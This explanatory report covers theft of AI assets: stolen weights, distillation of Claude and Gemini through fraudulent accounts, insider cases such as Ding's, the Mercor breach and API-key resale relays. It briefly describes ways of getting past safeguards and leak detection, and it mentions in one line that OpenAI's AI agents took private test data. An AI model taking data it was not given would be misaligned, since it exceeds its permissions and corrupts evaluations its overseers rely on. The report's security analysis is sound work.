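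How much the developer can find out depends on how the thief uses the copy. If someone publishes the file, the developer can compare the weights directly with its own, and a watermark might show which server the copy came from. If the thief offers the model as an online service, the developer sees only the answers, but it can send the same questions to the service and to its own model and test whether the answers are too similar to be a coincidence. Rinberg and colleagues describe several such statistical tests, which researchers designed to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises.

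Such tests are less reliable once the thief has retrained the model. Similar answers also don't prove theft, because a rival may have trained its own model on the first model's answers. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would probably need the suspect's weights, which the suspect has no reason to provide.

If a thief uses the model only in private, as a government could, outsiders have nothing to test. After the theft, hiding it therefore gets easier for a government but harder for a criminal who wants customers. The best opportunity to catch a government is while the data is leaving.

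### How fast the value fades

A stolen model is worth only as much as its advantage over what the thief could get lawfully. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and anyone can download them without risk. If the gap were six months, a thief who began copying a model on its release day and finished in 28 hours would keep that advantage for most of the six months. A thief who needed 200 days would finish after an equally good open-weight model had been released. Slowing a transfer from days to months can therefore be nearly as good as stopping it, at least against thieves who want the best general-purpose model.

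Falling prices further shorten the useful life of stolen weights. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every three months. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

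Suppose a criminal steals a model and sells access to it at just under the developer's price. Six months later, at Epoch AI's average rate, customers could get the same score legally for a little over a quarter of that price. Cheaper chips and faster software would lower the thief's costs too, but the thief would still be running the old model while legitimate companies moved to smaller ones that did equally well. A stolen model could therefore lose as much of its price in six months as a stolen video recorder lost in seven years.

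Benchmark prices matter less to thieves who want a model without safeguards, although people also remove the safeguards from open-weight models. A state might also want the weights so that it could find weaknesses in the developer's products. It could search privately for inputs that get past the safeguards, then try them on the public version. The stolen copy would stay useful for this as long as the developer kept selling that model or closely related ones. A model stolen before its release would also stay valuable for longer than one already on sale, because the thief would have it before any competitor could try to match it.

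### Thefts and leaks so far

In the two best-known leaks of model weights, the leakers already had permission to hold them. In February 2023, Meta began giving its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the files for anyone to download, and copies spread faster than Meta could have them taken down. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 gigabytes, roughly an eighth of the terabyte in the calculation above. Within days of the leak, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop, which shows how quickly the skill needed to run a model can drop once it is public and small enough for hobbyists.

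The other leak involved the French developer Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a 70-billion-parameter model, and people who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model Mistral sold. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, later confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and described it as a compressed, watermarked version of an old model.

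Neither leaker had to defeat the developer's security or hide a transfer from its network, because the developer had already sent the files out. Both gave the models away, so neither seems to have been looking for a buyer. The leaks show that every partner who receives a copy is another possible source of a leak, but they are poor evidence of how hard it would be to take weights from a company that keeps them on its own servers.

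The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, public theft of weights as of December 2025. The closest case since then has been at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026, intruders used its internal credentials to reach customer accounts. Later that month, intruders got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the company as saying the October investigation found that "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" were affected in a limited set of accounts. A Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, lists unfinished model weights among the data the intruders reached.

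This appears to be a real break-in that exposed weights, unlike the leaks at Meta and Mistral. But the weights belonged to customers of a hosting company, and none of the reports describes them as a leading developer's finished model. Many were probably adapted versions of open-weight models, which would be worth little to anyone except the customer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a separate intrusion at the company, which hosts a large public collection of models. The intruder reached internal datasets and credentials. No theft of a leading developer's weights seems to have become public in the year after the safety report's cut-off.

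The thieves who reached some weights at Fireworks may have done so while seeking access they could resell. Greig reports that investigators attributed the early October breach to a well-known group that steals for money, and that Fireworks linked its breaches to the wider trade in hijacked model access. In the other cases Google's researchers examined, the attackers mainly wanted tokens and credentials.

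## Why do rivals copy a model's answers instead of its weights?

A developer that wants a rival model's skills can often get them as a customer, by sending the model questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, in which the stronger model is called the teacher and the other the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model is contentious, especially when a company uses false accounts to do it.

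### How distillation works

A distiller starts by choosing a skill, such as programming, and collecting questions that call for it. It puts these to the teacher, preferably getting the reasoning as well as the answer, and discards any answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. The student then learns to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

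L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where q is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher actually wrote. L is small when the student would probably have given the same answer itself.

In 2015, when distillation had a narrower meaning, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google described a student model that learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, including the ones the teacher had nearly chosen. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial services don't give customers the probabilities this requires, so a rival can copy only what the teacher wrote.

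*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

Rivals can also use the model they are copying to grade their own model's work. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scores well as a model practises tasks.

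A model's worked solutions are much more useful for training a copy than its final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On a test of school word problems, Llama scored 0.8 percent before training, 3.4 percent after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on the solutions. The benefit was far smaller on a harder mathematics test, where it scored 12 to 16 percent with the solutions and 11 percent with answers alone. The near-zero starting scores suggest that some of the improvement came from learning how to set out an answer. Training on summaries of the reasoning helped less than training on the full text, but it still helped, so a developer that shows customers only summaries makes distillation harder without preventing it.

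### What the answers leave out

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including behaviour that nobody has thought to ask for. A distiller gets an imitation of whatever the questions brought out, though the imitation can sometimes pick up more. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that training a teacher on the questions of a science test also improved its students' results on that test, even if the students had trained only on sequences of numbers the teacher had written. But a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger may not reach the student if the training examples never show it.

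Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo quoted by Asia Times that models distilled in secret "do not replicate the full performance of the original". That is probably true of most such models, though not necessarily all. Lambert notes that one of Anthropic's mid-sized models was for a time better than its largest released model, and he attributes this largely to good distillation inside the company.

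Imitating a model also takes work. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a later post by Lambert, describes the teacher's answers as the start of a long process. The developer still has to generate and filter more examples, then run reinforcement learning at scale, in which the student learns mainly from its own attempts. That takes chips and engineers, as running stolen weights does. But a distiller can choose a student that fits its chips and doesn't need the secret code that goes with the teacher's weights.

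### The reported campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based these attributions on IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers.

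Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers a wider range of distillers. Google disrupted attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy its Gemini models. In one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, someone tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. In 2025, Google's analysts saw none of the state hacking groups they track attack frontier models directly. They observed that thieves of advanced technology used to have to break into a company, but for many AI services this is "no longer required".

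The broadest accusations are in a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

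The agencies published little of the evidence behind these conclusions, and some of their dates conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates of the DeepSeek models, but the advisory doesn't mention any. Anthropic's account is more specific, although Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. According to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, the Chinese embassy in Washington denied the American accusations and said that Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property seriously.

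### Why answers make an easy target

By the criminologists' measures, a model's answers are far more available than its weights, because the developer sells them. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, but distillers get around this by buying access from resellers.

Distillation can require a lot of data, but the difficulty of moving it is hardly a limit. Lambert guesses that each exchange in the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would make 150 to 400 billion in all. At four bytes a token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, about the same as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. A limit on outgoing data would not stop this, because the service exists to send answers. Checking the answers for hidden data would not stop it either, because they are genuine. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, collecting them all would cost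 $1.5 million to $4 million. The American agencies report that distillers save money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them.

A distillation campaign is harder to hide than a single request, which looks like ordinary work. Anthropic's figures average only about 700 exchanges per account, but Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which means at least 3,400 each on average. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because many accounts sent similar prompts aimed at the same few skills. Distillers respond by mixing their requests with other people's, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Nobody knows how many campaigns escaped notice.

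A distilled model is less risky to use than stolen weights. Its weights differ from the original's, so the distiller can sell it or publish it under its own name. Lambert explains that Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude because they have learned from Claude's text, but this is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign.

Distillers can also copy newer models as they are released, whereas a thief who steals a model's weights gets only that model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

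### Is it theft?

Distillation is common and not itself illegal. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without its permission. Violating these terms is different from hacking into a server, although using false accounts may create other legal problems. Google calls unauthorised distillation intellectual property theft. According to the Reuters investigation, American officials told Chinese regulators in July 2026 that some of this activity could amount to such theft. The Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitments.

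A bill that the US House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026 would authorise sanctions on foreign companies responsible for distillation campaigns, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for distillation.

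The legal question affects what rivals choose to copy because it changes their risk. An engineer who would never break into a competitor's network may see nothing wrong with training on answers from the competitor's model, particularly when academics and smaller companies have long done the same.

### How much does it help?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

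Independent researchers mostly side with the second view. Lambert thinks the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have had a negligible effect. He accepts that the Moonshot and MiniMax collections could have noticeably improved those companies' models, since his own team used only 20 billion tokens of such data to fine-tune an open model. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) calls frontier models' output a good starting point for teaching a student model to reason, but "far from being the primary driver of progress" at Chinese companies.

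The American agencies wrote that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3, but Lambert had judged from the release dates that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data too late for it to make much difference.

The best test of how much rivals depend on copying a model's answers is what happens when those answers become harder to get. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, according to people familiar with its plans cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. New American limits on computing power could postpone the release to 2027. Z.AI still released another model in November, built on an older one. This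 is one anonymous account, but it suggests that distillation saves at least some developers a good deal of time. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't build their models without it.

### Who would still want the weights?

Most rival developers probably have less reason to steal a model's weights because they can train on its answers instead. This method, called distillation, gives them the skills they lack most at a modest price and with little risk of prison. The lack of reported break-ins by rivals fits this explanation, though it could have other causes. Distillation may also reduce other thieves' interest, because a stolen model loses its advantage sooner if distillation helps open-weight developers catch up sooner.

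Some government users also settle for answers. Chinese military researchers have trained systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). But an intelligence agency that wants to use the model in secret has a reason to prefer the weights, because every question it sends to a commercial service reveals something about its interests to the developer. An agency looking for weaknesses in the original model would also learn more from the weights than from an imitation.

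Copying answers is less clearly the better option for people who want a model without safeguards. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. But a model that refuses dangerous requests provides few examples of how to carry them out, so a distiller has to build those abilities from related skills. Someone who stole the weights could instead retrain the model to stop refusing. People can legally do the same with open-weight models, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from one costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Stolen weights would therefore mainly attract people who need abilities that no open model has yet.

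Thieves probably still have the most reason to steal the weights of unreleased models, because outsiders can't buy those models' answers. But if they wait, a comparable model may become openly available. In April 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. By September, the committee reports, an American developer had found that an open-weight Z.AI model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete programs to exploit software flaws. Five months is still a long time for a government that wants to find those flaws before its opponents do.

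Stronger defences against distillation could make weights more attractive again. Anthropic now stops many customers from editing the conversation around Claude's recorded reasoning, and says on a help page that such editing is a common way to extract training material. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, altered the style of a teacher model's answers to suspicious requests so that students learned less from them, while ordinary customers got normal answers. If such methods work well, some rivals will do their own research or settle for a weaker model, and others might turn to theft. In April 2026 testimony to a House committee on China, Yusuf Mahmood described distillation, espionage and theft as parts of an escalating effort to obtain American AI. No public case yet shows a company moving from distillation to stealing weights.

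## What do thieves want from training data and research secrets?

A rival that trains on a model's answers learns what the model can do, but not how the developer built it. The rival would need the developer's training data and research secrets to find that out. Thieves have good reason to want some kinds of this material and ignore others.

### Four kinds of material

The sizes and shelf lives below are rough estimates.

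| Material | Size | Likely takers | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk pretraining text | Tens of terabytes | Few, since much of it is public | Newer collections, slowly |
| Expert-written examples and training tasks | Megabytes to gigabytes | Rival developers and data suppliers | Models that have mastered the tasks |
| Private test sets | Usually megabytes | Anyone who wants a model to score well | Publication, or suspicion that they have leaked |
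| Research secrets | One sentence to some gigabytes | Rival developers and state services | Publication, or independent discovery |

Bulk pretraining text, from which a model first learns language, is the least attractive of these. At one megabyte a second, a 60-terabyte collection would take almost two years to send out. Anyone can also download something similar, such as FineWeb, a free collection of about 15 trillion tokens from public web pages that Hugging Face released in 2024. A rival would gain mainly from the developer's filtering rules and the proportions of each kind of text it uses, both of which fit in a short document.

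Expert-written data is much smaller and costs far more per page. Developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write example answers, grade a model's attempts and design practice tasks. A thousand-word answer takes up about six kilobytes, so 100,000 of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. If each answer cost $100 to produce, the full set would cost $10 million.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing more from such a task once it succeeds at every attempt. A developer with a weaker model could therefore still use tasks that the leading company has finished with.

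Owners of private test sets keep the questions secret so that models can't train on them. A developer with a stolen copy could raise its model's score without improving the model, but the score would be worth little once others suspected the leak. That limits the market for human thieves, although OpenAI's AI agents took private test data in July 2026.

Research secrets include code, hardware designs and training recipes. A recipe is the set of choices made in building a model, such as the mixture of text, the shape of the network, how fast training adjusts the weights and which methods are used after the first stage of training.

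### How a recipe fits in a notebook

Developers find good recipes through expensive experiments, but the results take up almost no space. If researchers test a thousand versions of a method, they can record which one worked best in ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A hundred such results would take up 125 bytes, about as much as a text message.

A reader would also need to know what the options were, so a usable recipe might run to several pages. An engineer could still write those pages in a notebook or remember the important parts, and the company's network monitoring software would record nothing. Knowledge of failed experiments is just as easy to take. It can save a rival months, and nobody outside the rival can tell that it skipped an experiment.

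Code and chip designs are harder to remember because they contain so many details that matter. Some knowledge also loses value outside the company that produced it. When the Google engineer Linwei Ding was looking for work in China, a recruiter told him that one company worried his experience was too specific. The Wire China reports that the company thought Google's staff might not adapt well elsewhere because Google had developed most of its systems itself.

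### What Ding took from Google

Ding's is the best documented of the insider cases because it went to trial. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. In the spring of 2022, while talking to a Chinese start-up about a job, he began uploading confidential material to a personal account.

He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. This got the material past Google's leak-detection software, according to the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. He converted 129 files on the first day and eventually uploaded more than 14,000 pages, including 4,374 screenshots, which probably came to a few gigabytes at most.

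Prosecutors identified trade secrets in 105 of the documents. The secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, a specialised network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Model weights were not among the seven categories of trade secret in the case.

The two sides at trial disputed how much the documents were worth. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), the prosecution said its experts had testified that the documents would let someone "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years to build. The defence replied that over 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, that some had no confidentiality notice and that some of the information was already in patents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding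 had sent the files to anyone, though he downloaded them to his own computer shortly before he resigned.

Google took more than eighteen months to discover the scale of the copying. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed a later upload of 66 files, questioned Ding, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Three weeks later, after a tip about his business activities in Beijing, they checked his laptop's logs and found hundreds more uploads.

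In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft convictions. In his view, the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

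In September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Two accusations

The other two insider cases rest on allegations. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Its *Complaint* (2025) includes claims of breach of a confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets and fraud. xAI alleges that Li uploaded confidential data to personal storage three days before he resigned to join OpenAI, according to PPC Land. It also says he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, and had recently sold about $7 million of company shares,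 according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging employees to bring secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and dismissed an amended version later in the year. Her rulings concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li had stolen anything.

The second accusation is that an OpenAI engineer planted an audio recorder in the company's executive conference room in San Francisco. On September 30, 2026, staff found the recorder behind a television, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. The FBI arrested the engineer on October 9. According to the criminal complaint, as summarised in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), executives used the room to discuss unpublished research,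 product plans and dealings with governments. Prosecutors also say that the engineer had no authority to enter the room and that security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag.

The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and prosecutors have not publicly established who was meant to receive them. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

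If the accusation is true, it shows how little data a thief needs to take. An hour of compressed speech takes up about ten megabytes, and a meeting can reveal plans and doubts that nobody has written down. A listener would also hear which results the executives think matter. Someone with thousands of pages of documents would have to work that out alone.

### The data that went on sale

Outsiders have targeted companies that supply AI developers. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and keys from machines that installed the library. The infected versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After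 LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, but Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected.

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the gang had published samples, apparently including workplace messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed the breach but not what the gang said it had taken.

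An unconfirmed breakdown in Captain Compliance's *AI’s Dirty Secret Exposed* lists 939 gigabytes of source code, 211 gigabytes of user records and about three terabytes of contractors' interview videos and identity documents. By that account, the videos and identity documents made up nearly three-quarters of the haul. They may be worth something to fraudsters but do little to improve a language model. A rival developer would gain most from the tasks, the marking instructions and any notes on what Mercor's customers had ordered, but it is unclear how much of that leaked.

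Lapsus$ reportedly began auctioning the data within days, allegedly asking $1 million for non-exclusive use (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). Kannegieter points out in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so a buyer could in theory have got months of work for less than Mercor pays them in a day.

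The low price may mean that the files contained little of the contractors' best work. It may also be low because a developer gains less from data that its competitors can buy too, and because a large company would risk prosecution and lawsuits by buying it. No public report shows that anyone paid, so the asking price is weak evidence of resale value.

The offer suggests that expert data is easier to sell than a secret method, because a seller can show a buyer a few examples without giving away the rest. Lapsus$ could also have demanded a ransom from the data's owner.

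The breach harmed Mercor whether or not a rival bought the files. Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI began investigating whether its own training data had leaked. Bindley (2026) reported in *USA* that contractors filed at least seven class-action suits within weeks.

### What Cathedral reached at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded the start-up. Its researchers were working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws, and said they meant no harm.

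The agents got in through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. They reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages about advanced AI models. Cathedral argued that ordinary business software could expose even the most advanced companies.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but called it limited. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the company said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The researchers saw some customers' business contacts and basic account records, but no model weights, AI system code or conversations between customers and models. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security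 risk and breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum.

Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for *The Washington Post*, thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said many companies struggle with the risks of outside software but that Anthropic could have managed them better.

According to both accounts, the agents never reached the weights. That is reassuring about Anthropic's most closely guarded files, but less so about research secrets, which appear wherever researchers talk to each other. A short exchange about why an experiment failed could help a rival, and a messaging system holds thousands of exchanges that nobody has classified as secret.

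### Worth or reach?

The human insiders in these cases took, or allegedly tried to take, things much smaller than a model, perhaps because those things were worth more to them. Ding wanted to found a company that would build computing systems for other developers, so designs for such systems were more useful to him than a finished model. Prosecutors said he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for technical details, which suggests he was choosing files for a purpose.

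But he also took what he could easily access. The documents concerned the systems he worked on, and if the defence was right, much of Google's workforce could have opened many of them. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which suggests he had not compared the company's assets and picked the best. The earlier leaks at Meta and Mistral also suggest that access matters, because the people who released those weights already had copies.

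Li's case could provide a better test. xAI says he had access to components across its whole technology stack, so he may have had more to choose from than Ding. But we can't learn much from his choices unless we know whether he could have copied the weights and a court establishes what he took.

The OpenAI case, if prosecutors prove it, would suggest that thieves target research secrets for their value, because an engineer who hides a recorder in a room he isn't allowed to enter is going out of his way to get something hard to reach. Even then, he may have chosen conversations over the weights because copying a terabyte would be more likely to set off an alarm.

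Ding's access probably explains much of what he took, but it can't explain everything, and three cases are too few to measure the effect of access. An insider leaving for a rival would often do better to take small files even if he could reach the weights, because the new employer could hide its use of a copied method more easily than its use of a copied model.

### Hiring the person instead

A company can get much of the same knowledge lawfully by hiring the researcher. In August 2022 the chairman of the Chinese start-up that had offered Ding a job asked him to tell its engineers about Google's internal library. When the chairman asked whether confidentiality rules applied, Ding replied that they covered the documents but "knowledge is not" covered after someone leaves the job.

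Workers may take their general skills and experience to a new employer, but courts can treat a specific trade secret as stolen even if the worker took it only in memory. It is hard to prove, though, that an engineer chose a setting because of a former employer's experiment. US federal law also forbids courts to block someone from a new job merely because of what that person knows, and California courts won't enforce most noncompete agreements.

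xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how much protection ordinary recruitment gets. Eight xAI employees had moved to OpenAI at around the same time, and xAI objected to questions that OpenAI asked Li about his past projects. Judge Lin called such questions a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. A ruling for xAI, she wrote, could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

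An insider can therefore benefit by getting a new job instead of finding a buyer. The start-up offered Ding 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,000, to become its chief technology officer. The evidence doesn't show that it was paying for stolen files, but his experience at Google was what he had to offer. A researcher is also more useful to an employer than a document, because the researcher can answer questions and adapt a method to different chips.

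Hiring researchers has limits too, because each one knows only part of a large project and forgets details. An employer that wanted exact chip designs or working code would still need the files. Intelligence services would also have trouble openly recruiting a rival country's researchers, so they have more reason than an ordinary competitor to look for an insider who will copy documents.

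## Why are API keys and computing credits stolen so often?

Almost anyone who uses AI could save money with someone else's API key, while few people could use a chip design or a rival's training recipe. LLMjacking is the use or resale of access to AI models that someone else is paying for, and is named after the large language models (LLMs) behind most AI services. In *LLMjacking*, a post for the cloud security company Sysdig, Morin (2026) dates its first appearance to May 2024. Less than two years later, one marketplace for unauthorised access was advertising discounts and taking payment by PayPal.

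Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of stolen keys. They are overrepresented among reported thefts because their owners get billed for the thieves' usage. Most of the figures come from companies that sell security products or investigate break-ins for a fee, and these companies tend to hear about the worst cases. But several of them have found resale services with advertised prices, which is direct evidence of a market.

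### From exposure to revocation

Most stolen keys are exposed through carelessness or malware. Programmers leave them in published code or in files that strangers can open. Phishing messages trick people into giving them away. Infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords and similar secrets, copy keys from infected computers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant, investigated in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the intruders most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, then searched the victim's code, logs and databases for more. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that several victims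 had never turned on their cloud provider's AI services, so the intruders turned them on. So even a company that doesn't use AI can get a large AI bill.

The identity-security company Okta examined one batch of infostealer data that criminals released free on Telegram in August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained 24 AI keys that still worked, fewer than one for every 200 machines. But criminals give such batches away to attract paying subscribers, so someone may already have removed the best keys. Okta also found 561 session tokens for Anthropic accounts, 164 of which had not expired. A valid session token could let a thief into an account without a password.

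A thief then sends a few small requests to check that the key works and find out which models it unlocks. Software can do this for thousands of keys at once. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves added an exposed credential to a resale service within minutes of stealing it.

Many resellers keep the stolen keys and pool them behind a relay, a server that passes customers' requests on to the AI provider. Each customer gets a separate key that works only with the relay, whose software picks a stolen key for each request. Google's analysts call these services "LLM Mixers", while others call them transfer stations. If an owner cancels one key, the relay switches to another, and the customer may not notice. Customers never see the stolen keys, so they can't copy them and resell them in competition with the reseller.

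Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that the security firm Team Cymru found more than 10,000 relay servers hiding suspicious AI traffic from China. But the firm analysed a sample of only 100, and using hacked accounts was just one of several purposes. Some groups of servers helped people get around national restrictions, and others appeared to be collecting answers for distillation. The number of servers is therefore a poor measure of how much access thieves have stolen.

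A stolen key stops working when someone cancels it, when it expires or when it reaches a spending limit. An intruder who controls the victim's cloud account can delay losing access by issuing new keys. One attacker in Google's investigations kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts, a tactic the analysts call "burn and rotate". According to Sugue, the attacker also watched the victim's billing page to see how fast costs were rising.

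### Why a key suits a thief

API keys fit CRAVED, Clarke's list of the properties of hot products, better than most of the goods he studied. A typical key is about 100 characters (100 bytes), so a thief could photograph it or copy it by hand, and it is too small for any limit on outgoing data to stop.

Keys also work almost anywhere. A bank can ask a customer to confirm a payment by phone, but programs send requests to AI services with nobody there to confirm them. An AI service therefore normally accepts a key without other proof of identity, from any computer that can reach the service, unless the owner has limited the key to certain network addresses.

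API keys have also become widely available. Many AI tools need a key to run, and the quickest way to supply one is to paste it into a settings file. Okta found that some newer infostealers search specifically for those files.

A thief with a stolen API key can run up a bill far larger than the owner meant to pay. Unit 42 explains that many AI providers set no usage limit by default, because they don't want to interrupt their customers' work, and charge customers at the end of a billing cycle. It warns that the cost could bankrupt a small business.

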